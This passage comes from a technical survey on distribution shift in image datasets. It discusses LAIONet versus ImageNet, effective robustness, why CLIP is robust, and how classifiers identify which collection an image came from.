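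Shirali and Hardt attribute the first loss to the greater variety of LAIONet's pictures. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's pictures resemble one another less than ImageNet's do, as measured by CLIP, and the classifiers did worst in the classes where this difference was greatest. For example, LAIONet includes pillows that aren't rectangular, and it shows bolete mushrooms in frying pans as well as in woods.

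They explain the difference in variety with two causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what. In both, the class Y gives rise to a picture X and a text T. In LAIONet, whether a picture gets in, S, depends only on its text, so once the text is fixed, selection has no further effect on what the picture looks like:

P(X | T, S = 1) = P(X | T)

A caption that mentions a pillow rarely gives the pillow's shape, the lighting or the angle, so these can vary freely among pictures chosen by caption. Shirali and Hardt call the caption an information bottleneck. Their graph for ImageNet has an extra arrow from the picture to the selection, because workers looked at each picture before accepting it. They could reject a pillow because it had an odd shape or because they didn't recognise it. The accepted pictures are therefore more typical than pictures of pillows in general, and the class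 is narrower than its definition.

### Testing the causal argument

LAIONet alone cannot establish this, because its images differ from ImageNet's in source as well as in how they were selected. ImageNet's images came largely from Flickr, while LAION's came from all kinds of web pages and include more graphics. Shirali and Hardt therefore give three further arguments.

The first is the most convincing because it compares the three versions of ImageNet-V2, which all come from the same pool of pictures. The version with the lowest selection frequency is about as varied as LAIONet. As the selection frequency rises, the pictures in each class become more alike and the collection becomes more like ImageNet. This fits the finding by Engstrom and colleagues that the "matched" version was selected less strictly than the original. But a class that contains some wrong or confusing pictures will also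 look more varied, so part of the extra variety may be error.

The second argument uses the original Flickr text, which other researchers have recovered for about a third of ImageNet's pictures. Some of these texts fit their picture's class poorly and fit many other classes better, so they can't alone explain why the pictures were selected. The look of the pictures may have influenced the selection, but so may other text that the researchers didn't recover.

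For the third, Shirali and Hardt looked up the LAION picture whose text was most similar to each recovered text. These pictures were more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes. But the texts didn't match exactly, and loose matches themselves add variety. When Shirali and Hardt required closer matches, the pictures became more like ImageNet's, although a difference remained at every level of similarity they could test.

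The argument also assumes that LAIONet's pictures are more varied than ImageNet's but no harder to recognise. The evidence is that CLIP's accuracy as a classifier differs by only 2% between the two datasets. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet. The advantage could be large, because CLIP was used to select the pictures at two stages. LAION's makers kept a picture only if CLIP placed it close to its text, and Shirali and Hardt kept it only if CLIP placed the text close to the name and definition of the class. CLIP classifies a picture by picking the class whose name and definition are closest to it, so the two filters had probably already removed many pictures that CLIP would have got wrong.

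Shirali and Hardt rebuilt the test set using MPNet, a text-only model, instead of CLIP at the second stage. The drop for ImageNet classifiers grew to between 10 and 15 points, so CLIP's filtering didn't cause the drop and may even have reduced it by removing difficult pictures. When they kept only the 50 pictures per class with the best-fitting text, the classifiers that did well on ImageNet dropped 7 to 10 points. Neither version shows that the pictures are as easy as ImageNet's, because the only other check on difficulty also uses CLIP, to measure how close each picture is to the text for its class.

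Some of the drop in accuracy occurs because ImageNet and LAIONet apply the same label to different things. In ImageNet, "brass" means a memorial plaque, but captions use the word for anything made of the metal. ImageNet's "grille" means the front of a car, while LAIONet includes other kinds of grilles. Shirali and Hardt found that few classes have very large drops for this reason, and that these classes hardly affect the average. They did not measure how often milder mismatches occur in other classes, and nobody checked whether the pictures contained the objects named in their captions.

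Two tests would help to separate the effect of LAIONet's greater variety from the effects of harder pictures and wrong labels. One is to have people label a mixture of pictures from ImageNet and LAIONet, as Shankar and colleagues did with ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. The other is to train a classifier on part of LAIONet, which probably has enough pictures for at least its more common classes, and test it on the rest. If that classifier also scored 5 to 12 points below what ImageNet classifiers score on ImageNet, LAIONet's pictures would be harder or its labels worse. If it did much better than the ImageNet classifiers on the same LAIONet pictures, ImageNet's narrow selection would be a more likely cause.

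## Comparing many models across sources

One model's drop in accuracy between two datasets is hard to judge on its own. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that scores 80% on an old test and 75% on a new one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model is better on both tests but loses 14 points instead of 5. Whether it is less robust depends on how models that score 90% on the old test usually score on the new one, and finding that out requires testing many models.

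Researchers put them on a scatter plot. Each model is a dot, with its accuracy on the old test along the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the new one up the vertical axis. A model that loses nothing lies on the diagonal. Ordinary ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt test set, lie below the diagonal and close to a single line. Taori and colleagues call a model's height above such a line its effective robustness:

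ρ(f) = acc_new(f) − β(acc_old(f))

Here β(x) is the new accuracy that the line predicts for a model with original accuracy x. For β, we can use the line Recht and colleagues found, 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. A small version of CLIP scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 56.0% on ImageNet-V2. The line predicts 1.11 × 63.4 − 20.2 = 50.2%, so ρ is 5.8 points. CLIP loses 7.4 points, but an ImageNet-trained model with the same original accuracy would lose about 13.

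A method can also raise ρ by lowering a model's accuracy on the old test, so Taori and colleagues check whether it improves accuracy on the new test as well. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image averaged 6.7 points above the line. Yet the ResNet-50 networks trained this way scored an average of 8.5 points lower on that test than the ordinary ResNet-50.

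### Where the line holds and where it breaks

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models. For each new test set, they fitted a line predicting a model's accuracy from its ImageNet accuracy, using the 78 models that had no special robustness training. The line explained practically all the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions. Training against noise, blur or deliberate attacks rarely raised a model above these lines. Much larger training sets sometimes did, but only slightly. One network trained on 300 million extra Google pictures was 7.5 points less accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, instead of the predicted 8.6, while another trained on the same pictures was slightly below the line. Training on less of ImageNet, down to a thirty-second of it, only moved models along the line.

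Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this to other datasets, using more than 3,000 trained models and plotting their accuracies on the probit scale. The line explained 99% of the variation for CIFAR-10 models tested on CINIC-10 pictures, which come from ImageNet, and 98% for satellite images from later years. On CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks, as did networks whose training stopped early. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues doesn't predict this pattern, because it only limits how high the error on the new dataset can be.

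The pattern has exceptions:

- On slides of breast tissue, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital.
- On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, the line explained only 54% of the variation among models trained from scratch. Models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line.
- When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10's test pictures, the line explained 44%. With noise that varied across pixels in the way the pictures themselves do, it explained 93%.
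- ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than that network score near zero on it. Above that level, each point gained on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A, so the plot has a sharp bend.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models that do better on the old data do worse on the new.

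Miller and colleagues give a simple mathematical case in which a line must appear. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each input is a list of d numbers, normally distributed around yμ with spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ is right with probability Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). In the new data, the class centre moves from μ to aμ + bΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes cσ. On the probit scale,

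new accuracy = (a/c) × old accuracy + (b/cσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

In many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given θ, so the last term is nearly zero and all the classifiers fall on one line with slope a/c. This requires the change in the data to be unrelated to what the classifiers learned. ImageNet-A breaks that condition because its pictures were chosen because a particular network got them wrong. Independent pixel noise breaks a different condition, because it changes the shape of the distribution as well as its spread.

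### Two explanations for one line

On the probit scale, ImageNet-trained models score about 0.35 lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet. The new pictures could be harder by a fixed amount, or every model could have learned quirks that raised its score by 0.35 on the original pictures and didn't help on the new ones. Either would produce the same line when the two scores are plotted against each other, so adding more ImageNet-trained models would only fix the line's position more precisely. A plot with no clear line can be more informative. Some tissue classifiers kept their 95% accuracy at the new hospital, so the slides there were not too hard to classify, and the other classifiers must have failed because of what they had learned.

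Testing models that never trained on the old collection can separate the two explanations. These models should lose as much accuracy as the others if the new test is harder, and none if the others' drop comes from quirks. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained only on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 pictures, limiting their answers to the matching classes. At a given CIFAR-10 accuracy, these networks lost less accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 than networks trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. Miller and colleagues concluded that the drop comes partly from training on CIFAR-10 and partly from a harder test.

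How much comes from each is less certain. Two CLIP models with no specific training on CIFAR-10 were below the ImageNet networks and only slightly above the original line. As with Caltech101 and PASCAL, the split depends on which outside model is used to measure difficulty. But when ImageNet-trained networks were trained further on CIFAR-10, they fell on the original line, which suggests that training on CIFAR-10 moves models onto it.

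### Why CLIP is above the line

CLIP was the first model to score well above the line on several of these tests. It differs from ordinary ImageNet models in many ways, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested the possible causes separately.

To test the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. They trained one set of models on the pictures and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with class labels. Both sets fell along about the same line when accuracy on ImageNet was plotted against accuracy on the other test sets, so captions alone did not make the models more robust.

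They then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness without training on language. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures without text, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same 15 million pictures with their captions. Both models were above the ImageNet line, with similar effective robustness. Neither the wording of the class names given to CLIP nor its type of training objective explained its robustness, and earlier experiments had ruled out the number of training pictures. Fang and colleagues concluded that the cause was almost entirely the distribution of the training pictures.

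That does not explain why the distribution helps. Its pictures may be more varied, lack ImageNet's quirks, or include some like those in the new tests.

### Had CLIP seen the test pictures?

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked the last possibility on LAION, the public web collection. LAION contained near-copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-copies of only 0.04%. They then combined 200 million LAION pictures with ImageNet's training pictures, removed every picture that resembled a test picture more closely than any ImageNet training picture did, and trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent.

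| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION alone | 62.1 | 54.2 | 44.8 | 48.6 |
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.7 | 59.7 | 44.0 | 50.2 |
| Both, without lookalikes of ImageNet-V2 | 68.8 | 59.8 | 45.3 | 50.5 |
| Both, without lookalikes of ObjectNet | 68.8 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 50.1 |
| Both, without lookalikes of ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 59.5 | 44.1 | 44.8 |

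Removing lookalikes made almost no difference to accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Accuracy on drawings fell by 5.4 points to 44.8%, still far above the about 14% that the ImageNet line predicts for a model with this ImageNet accuracy.

In the first two rows, adding 1.1 million ImageNet pictures to 200 million others raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 5.5 on ImageNet-V2, but not at all on ObjectNet. Most of the gain therefore seems specific to pictures collected and labelled in ImageNet's way. The probit drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 also grew from 0.20 to 0.24, so a small part of the gain was specific to the original test set.

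*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, challenged the conclusion about drawings because the earlier pruning had removed close matches but left at least 11 million other drawings, paintings and graphics in the training set. A model could have learned from a sketch of a cat how to recognise a sketch of a dog. The researchers labelled thousands of LAION pictures by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, and used it to extract 57 million pictures that were almost all photographs. For comparison, they trained CLIP on a random 57 million pictures from LAION.

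On seven sets of renditions, the model trained on photographs averaged 22.0%, and the model trained on the random sample averaged 40.7%. With misplaced photographs removed from those test sets, the scores were 17.8% and 39.6%. CLIP's performance on drawings thus depends heavily on having drawings in its training data. On photographic tests, the two models were nearly level, at 36.9% and 37.6%. The photograph-only model was also as far above the ImageNet line on ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on all of LAION.

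The two papers' results therefore agree more closely on photographs than on drawings. Neither near-copies of the test pictures nor exposure to other styles explains CLIP's robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. Training photographs that resemble the test pictures in more general ways might explain it. Nobody has removed, for example, every LAION photograph of a household object in an odd position, and that category would be hard to define well enough to train a classifier for it.

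### How large the gaps are now

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) report scores in *Perception Encoder* for their own CLIP-style models (PE) and for Google's SigLIP 2. None of these models were separately trained on ImageNet's labels before the test. The table also includes the small CLIP model from above, with effective robustness calculated from the 2019 line.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Drop | Effective robustness | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes |
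|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small (2021) | 63.4 | 56.0 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 44.1 |
| SigLIP 2, small | 78.2 | 71.4 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 73.6 |
| PE, small | 78.4 | 71.7 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 71.9 |
| PE, medium | 83.5 | 77.9 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 84.7 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0 | 79.8 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 88.0 |
| PE, largest | 85.4 | 80.2 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 88.2 |

Accuracy now drops by about 5 points on ImageNet-V2, less than half the drop Recht and colleagues found. But effective robustness has not increased since the first CLIP. The newer models lose fewer points because they are more accurate overall, and on the probit scale all six drop by 0.19 to 0.21.

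This suggests a rough estimate of how much of the original drop came from quirks. If web-trained models have learned none of ImageNet's quirks, their drop of 0.20 measures how much harder ImageNet-V2 is, and the other 0.15 of the ImageNet models' drop comes from their training. The harder test would then account for about 7 of the 12 points lost by an ImageNet model with 75% accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues used annotators' votes to attribute 8 of 11.7 points to selection frequency. The two estimates are encouragingly close, but the assumption behind the first is doubtful because web-trained models may well have learned some of the same quirks.

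The change on ObjectNet is much larger, from 44% to 88%. The 88.2% covers only 113 classes, so it is not directly comparable with the 85.4% on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The largest PE model scores 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes.

Part of this progress came from better training methods. With the same training images, heavier cropping and changes in brightness raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points, so the data are not the only thing that matters. However, Bolya and colleagues chose such changes partly by their effect on tests that included ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2, so tuning may have somewhat inflated these scores.

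Models that learn from images without captions or labels have improved too. The network in *DINOv3* (2025), with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet added on top, scores 13 points higher on ObjectNet than its predecessor. It is 0.7 to 0.9 points behind SigLIP 2 and PE on ImageNet but level with them on ImageNet-V2.

Models still do worse on drawings and toys. Among the ImageNet test pictures with only one valid label, Volkov and colleagues marked 410 as drawings or toys. EfficientNetV2, a conventional image classifier, was 9.8 points less accurate on these than on all the single-label pictures. The drop was 7.3 points for DINOv3 and 2.3 points for GPT-5.4. With so few pictures, GPT-5.4's drop could be due to chance.

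### When the training data are the web

All these comparisons assume that the old test set comes from the same source as the model's training data and the new one from a different source. That was true of models trained only on ImageNet. But for CLIP, ImageNet is as much an outside collection as ImageNet-V2, and both consist largely of Flickr photographs, which web collections also contain. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) still treats ImageNet as the "in-distribution" test for CLIP and ImageNet-V2 as a shift. For such a model, effective robustness measures how much its behavior differs from that of ImageNet-trained models, rather than how well it handles data from outside its own training source.

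Source shift persists even when models train on web data. In Liu and He's tests, a network trained on LAION still did worse on Flickr pictures than one trained on Flickr. In Storkey's terms, the proportions of the sources change between training and testing, but few sources are entirely missing from the training data. We therefore need to know how many pictures of a given kind the model has seen, which we can no longer infer from the name of the collection.

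When a model's training data is undisclosed, only its developer can check whether it was trained on pictures similar to those in a test. OpenAI has not released the 400 million pictures used to train the original CLIP, and Google keeps the datasets used to train several competing models private. Bolya and colleagues suspect that one of these datasets, JFT-3B, was tuned for ImageNet. An evaluator can take new photographs after a model's training has ended and keep them off the web, which ensures that the model was not trained on them, but it may still have been trained on thousands of similar ones.

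## Identifying which collection an image came from

The tests so far compare collections through a task, such as recognising cars. A more direct method is to train a classifier to identify which collection each picture came from. This is dataset classification, which Torralba and Efros introduced in 2011 as a game called Name That Dataset. If two collections were random samples from the same pool of pictures, no classifier could do better than chance on pictures it had not trained on. A score reliably above chance therefore shows that the collections differ.

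Statisticians call this kind of comparison a two-sample test. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses a version in which one labels the pictures from one sample 0 and those from the other 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both samples come from the same distribution, the number of right answers on n test pictures behaves like the number of heads in n coin tosses, so accuracy is close to normally distributed, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 20,000 test pictures the standard deviation is 0.35 percentage points, and an accuracy of 51.1% would be three standard deviations above chance. A score at chance is weaker evidence that the distributions are the same, because the classifier may be too simple, or have had too few training pictures, to find a difference that exists.

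Accuracy depends on how reliably the collections can be told apart, not on how much their differences matter. Suppose outdoor scenes make up 70% of one collection and 40% of another. A classifier that assigns every outdoor scene to the first collection and every indoor scene to the second is right for 70% of the first and 60% of the second, an average of 65%. A tiny logo in the corner of every picture in one collection would raise accuracy to 100%, even if both collections showed the same objects photographed in the same way.

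### Twelve collections in 2011

Torralba and Efros took 1,000 random pictures from each of twelve collections, including the six from their cross-dataset tests, Corel's professional stock photographs, and COIL-100, which shows a hundred household objects on a black background. They trained linear classifiers on four simple descriptions of a picture, including a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail and a count of local edge patterns. The best classifier named the right collection for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% by chance, and its score was still rising as they added training pictures. It tended to confuse collections of the same kind, whether whole scenes or single objects, and often mixed up Caltech101 and Caltech-256.

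Much of this is unsurprising, since the makers of these collections wanted different things, such as city streets or countryside, and single objects or whole scenes. To reduce the effect of those choices, Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars, cropped from the pictures in five collections. The classifier still got 61% right, compared with 20% by chance. The most distinctive Caltech101 cars were shown from the side, ImageNet's were racing cars, and PASCAL's were shown from unusual angles. The cars in SUN09 and LabelMe looked alike, except that small objects often hid part of a LabelMe car.

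Most members of the two researchers' labs scored above 75% at a version of the game. Their task was easier than the classifier's because they saw three pictures from each collection together, the three that the classifier had ranked as most distinctive.

Tommasi and colleagues ran the test in 2015 on a partly different set of twelve collections and found that DeCAF features separated them much better than bag-of-words counts did. Collections photographed in laboratories, such as the toys of ETH80, were easy to identify with either type of feature. ImageNet, Caltech-256 and a set of pictures from the search engine Bing were the hardest to tell apart. All three have many classes and pictures.

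### Three collections from the web

Networks can also tell later collections apart, even though these are far larger and were meant to be varied. Liu and He tested this mainly on YFCC, CC and DataComp, using a million training pictures and 10,000 test pictures from each. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern network with 27 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), named the right collection for 84.7% of the test pictures, where chance is 33.3%. AlexNet, a design from 2012, reached 77.8%, and a version of ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

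Liu and He also tried every set of three from the six collections in their loss comparison, and accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. Of the twenty sets, only the four that contain both DataComp and LAION fell below 80%. Those two collections draw on the same source and use similar filters. A network that always recognised the third collection but could only guess between DataComp and LAION would score 66.7%, which is close to the accuracy on those four sets.

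A network can learn to identify which dataset an image came from even when one dataset is a careful replication of the other. ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet's validation set look very much alike to a person, but a network trained on 8,000 pictures from each told them apart with 81.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

Memorising training pictures can't produce such scores, because the test pictures are new. Liu and He also made three "pseudo-datasets" by drawing random samples from YFCC alone. The network could memorise which sample a picture belonged to when each had 10,000 pictures, but with 100,000 it failed to learn even the training pictures. It never did better than chance on new pictures. With the real collections, accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training pictures per collection to 80.1% with 100,000 and 84.7% with a million. The network had evidently found regularities that hold across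 each collection, but this control does not show what they are.

The cues may be traces of file processing. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail and leaves faint block patterns, and its settings may differ between collections. Liu and He tried to remove such traces by applying the same alteration to every training and test picture, and they trained a new network for each alteration they tried.

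| Change to every picture | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7 |
| Strong random changes of colour | 80.2 |
| Strong random noise | 75.1 |
| Strong blur | 78.1 |
| Reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 78.4 |
| Reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4 |

They concluded that low-level traces were not the main cause.

### Twenty people

Liu and He then asked twenty volunteers to identify which of the same three collections each picture came from. All had a background in machine learning, and fourteen had done research in computer vision. Each judged 100 pictures, with no time limit and free access to labelled training pictures. They averaged 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%. That average is 12 points above chance, far too large a lead to be luck over 2,000 judgements, so people can see some of the difference. The clues they mentioned included white backgrounds and single products for DataComp, people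 and scenery for YFCC, and cartoons for CC.

The vision researchers did no better than the others. Before hearing the result, nine of them also guessed how well a neural network would do, and seven guessed 80% or 90%. The network's high score therefore surprised specialists less than the gap between people and networks might suggest. Two later papers explain that gap in different ways.

### The case for content

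Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, converted the images into forms that keep only part of the information and trained a new classifier on each form. They used the same three collections and type of network, but trained for less time, and got 82.0% accuracy on unconverted images.

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The average colour of the picture | 48.5 |
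| A list of which objects are present | about 52 |
| All the pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| A new picture generated from a one-sentence caption | 58.1 |
| Boxes marked with the names of objects | 61.9 |
| A one-sentence caption | 63.8 |
| A paragraph-long caption | 66.1 |
| A segmentation map, coloured by kind of object or surface | 69.8 |
| A map of estimated distances from the camera | 73.1 |
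| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| The picture after compression and reconstruction by a variational autoencoder (VAE) | 77.4 |
| Squares of 16 × 16 pixels in random order | about 80 |
| The ordinary picture | 82.0 |

The most telling result came from a classifier that received only captions of the images, written by LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words. The classifier identified the source collection correctly 63.8% of the time from single sentences, so it must have picked up differences in what LLaVA had described.

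YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, DataComp has more products and graphics on plain backgrounds, and CC has some of both. Zeng and colleagues trace these differences to how the collections were assembled. YFCC comes from Flickr, where people upload personal photographs and landscapes. DataComp's makers favoured pictures resembling those in ImageNet, which usually show one central object.

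Outlines and distance maps gave higher scores than captions, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that the collections also differ considerably in shape and spatial layout. But shape also carries information about content, since a car's outline is often enough to identify it. The classifier did no better with both outlines and named boxes than with outlines alone. The rows of the table therefore overlap, so adding them up would not show how much of the 82% each cause explains. Layout seems to matter little when other information is available, since cutting the pictures into small squares and shuffling them lowered the score by only about two points.

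These results also help explain why people did so badly. A classifier given only a picture's average colour scores 48.5%, more than the volunteers' 45.4%, largely because YFCC's pictures are darker. A person browsing a few hundred examples could easily miss a slight difference in average brightness, while even a tiny network can learn it from a million. The number of examples matters for captions too. Zeng and colleagues gave OpenAI's general model GPT-4o 120 long captions from each collection and asked it to identify which collection new ones came from. It scored 52.9%, compared with 66.1% for the classifier trained on the full set of long captions. The volunteers' low scores therefore don't rule out large differences in content between the collections.

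### The case for original resolution

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, drew the opposite conclusion from the gap between people and networks, arguing that networks were using traces of each picture's original size, which people don't see. Pictures about 100 pixels across come most often from DataComp, and those about 640 pixels across come most often from CC.

A network receives every picture at a standard size, usually 224 by 224 pixels, but resizing leaves traces of the original size. Enlarging a 100-pixel picture makes it smooth, because the new pixels are filled in by interpolating between the old ones. Shrinking a 640-pixel picture packs its detail into fewer pixels and tends to leave sharper edges.

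Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to tell YFCC, CC and DataComp apart, using 10,000 pictures from each. They then fed these networks 1,000 computer-generated textures with no recognisable content, at each of two sizes. Separately, they trained the same kinds of network on altered pictures. All figures below are percentages.

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary pictures | Accuracy, two-step resizing | Accuracy, residual images | 100-pixel textures assigned to DataComp | 640-pixel textures assigned to DataComp | 640-pixel textures assigned to CC |
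|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.2 | 70.9 | 88.5 | 80.8 | 22.6 | 51.0 |
| MViTv2 | 86.5 | 68.4 | 89.4 | 74.6 | 26.0 | 49.3 |
| EfficientViT | 85.0 | 71.6 | 88.9 | 83.1 | 23.3 | 57.1 |

The textures provide the best evidence that resolution matters, because they test networks trained on ordinary pictures. Most other experiments on either side train a new network on altered pictures, which shows only that some information is available. Switching from 640-pixel to 100-pixel textures raised the share assigned to DataComp from about a quarter to about four-fifths, so size clearly affects these networks' answers. It is less clear how much size affects their answers on real photographs, which, unlike the textures, contain objects, colours and scenery that the networks can use besides the traces of resizing.

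Saleknia and Sabokrou used two-step resizing, shrinking every picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging it to 224 by 224, so that all pictures went through the same final enlargement whatever their original size. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points. Some of that drop must come from lost detail, because a 112 by 112 picture has only a quarter as many pixels as a 224 by 224 one.

Liu and He shrank pictures further, to 64 by 64 pixels, and lost only 6 points. At that size nearly every picture has been reduced, including those that started at 100 pixels, so most of the smoothness left by enlargement should be gone. Shrinking can also leave traces, especially if the program doesn't blur the picture first, but it is hard to see why these would be clearer at 64 pixels than at 112. The amount of training data more likely explains the difference in results. Liu and He used a hundred times as many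 pictures, enough for a network to learn other cues when the easiest one is gone.

To make a residual image, one resizes a picture to 224 by 224 pixels, returns it to its original size and subtracts one version from the other. Networks trained on residual images did slightly better than networks trained on the pictures themselves. This shows how much information resizing can carry, but the procedure also makes that information easier to find. A picture smaller than 224 pixels loses little when enlarged and shrunk back, so its residual should be almost blank, while the residual of a large picture contains all the fine detail lost in shrinking. That detail includes the edges of objects, so the residual also keeps some of the picture's content.

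Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute the rise in accuracy with more training pictures to resolution, since a larger sample gives a better estimate of each collection's typical image sizes. But they also show that 2,000 pictures are enough to estimate CC's distribution of sizes almost perfectly. By that explanation, the next 998,000 should add little, unless the network needs them to learn how to infer size from the pixels.

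Other work confirms that networks retain such traces. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 pretrained general-purpose networks. They left the networks unchanged and trained linear classifiers on their features. For models trained on pictures and captions, such as CLIP, these classifiers could identify how strongly a picture had been compressed, sharpened or resized, with accuracy above 80% for the best models. Self-supervised networks generally kept the fewest traces.

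### Clusters and linear classifiers

Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2 to measure differences in content alone. DINOv2 is a self-supervised network trained to give similar features to differently cropped and altered versions of a picture. They reduced its features to 20 numbers per picture and grouped the pictures into three clusters without using information about their sources. They then matched each cluster to a collection, choosing the matching that gave the highest accuracy. This accuracy was 47.0%, where chance is 33.3%. The same method recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 81.8% accuracy, and larger versions of DINOv2 did better on CIFAR-10 but not on the three collections. Saleknia and Sabokrou concluded that most of the apparent difference between the collections does not lie in their content.

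A clustering algorithm can score no better than chance even when two collections differ in content, because it groups pictures by whatever varies most. Imagine two collections of pet photographs, each half cats and half dogs, with all the animals in one indoors and all those in the other outdoors. If the features vary more between cats and dogs than between indoors and outdoors, the algorithm will make one cluster of cats and one of dogs. Each cluster will draw equally from both collections, so the score will be 50%, even though anyone told to look at the setting could sort the pictures without error. CIFAR-10 is an easy test of the method, because the differences between its classes, such as ships and cats, are also the largest differences among its pictures.

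Saleknia and Sabokrou varied the number of clusters from two to ten, and the clusters matched the collections only weakly at every number. This makes it less likely that each collection consists of a few distinctive groups of pictures. But ten clusters are very few for collections that contain thousands of kinds of scenes and objects.

A linear classifier trained on the same kind of DINOv2 features, with the collections' names as labels, reached 66.9%, 20 points more than clustering. The features therefore contain much more information about the source than the clusters show. Some of that information concerns resolution, as another experiment shows. The researchers enlarged DataComp pictures with a program that adds plausible fine detail, then tried to tell the enlarged versions from the originals.

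| Method, using DINOv2 | Accuracy on YFCC, CC and DataComp (%) | Accuracy on original and enlarged DataComp (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Clustering | 47.0 | 50.0 |
| Linear classifier on fixed features | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Part of the network trained further | 85.7 | 95.4 |

In the last column the content is the same on both sides, so the linear classifier must be detecting the effects of enlargement. The 66.9% therefore can't be treated as a measure of content alone. Clustering finds no sign of the difference in the last column, even though it is present in the features and a linear classifier can detect it three times out of four. Clustering could also miss a difference in content.

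Even the clusters show that the collections differ in content. Among correctly clustered pictures, Saleknia and Sabokrou found mostly people, clothing and indoor scenes for CC, products and graphics for DataComp, and landscapes, streets and vehicles for YFCC. Zeng and colleagues had found largely the same themes in the captions. This agreement only partly supports a difference in content, because looking only at correctly clustered pictures selects those most typical of their cluster.

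### What the two sides establish

Resizing is a poor explanation for the 63.8% score on captions. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder, and Ramos and colleagues found that models of that type keep the most traces of processing, so a blurry picture might get a slightly different description. But to produce that score, a picture's original size would have to change the description often and in a consistent direction, for instance by causing LLaVA to describe landscapes as products. The 58.1% score on pictures generated from captions is also evidence against resizing, because one model generated them all and they share no traces with the original files.

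The VAE result is weaker evidence that the classifier relies on content than Zeng and colleagues suggest. They reasoned that compressing and reconstructing a picture would suppress traces of processing, so the small fall in accuracy, from 82.0% to 77.4%, meant that such traces mattered little. But a VAE is trained to reproduce its input, so if an enlarged picture is smooth, a good reconstruction will be smooth too.

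Liu and He also give evidence that the networks use image content. They took networks trained only to name collections, fixed their features, and trained a linear classifier on those features to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With features from a network trained on YFCC, CC and DataComp, the classifier got 27.7% right, compared with 6.7% for a network with random parameters and 68.0% for one trained by masked autoencoding. Learning to tell the collections apart had therefore given the network features useful for recognising objects. However, almost any training on photographs might teach a network to detect edges and textures, so a better comparison would be a network trained to name a picture's original size.

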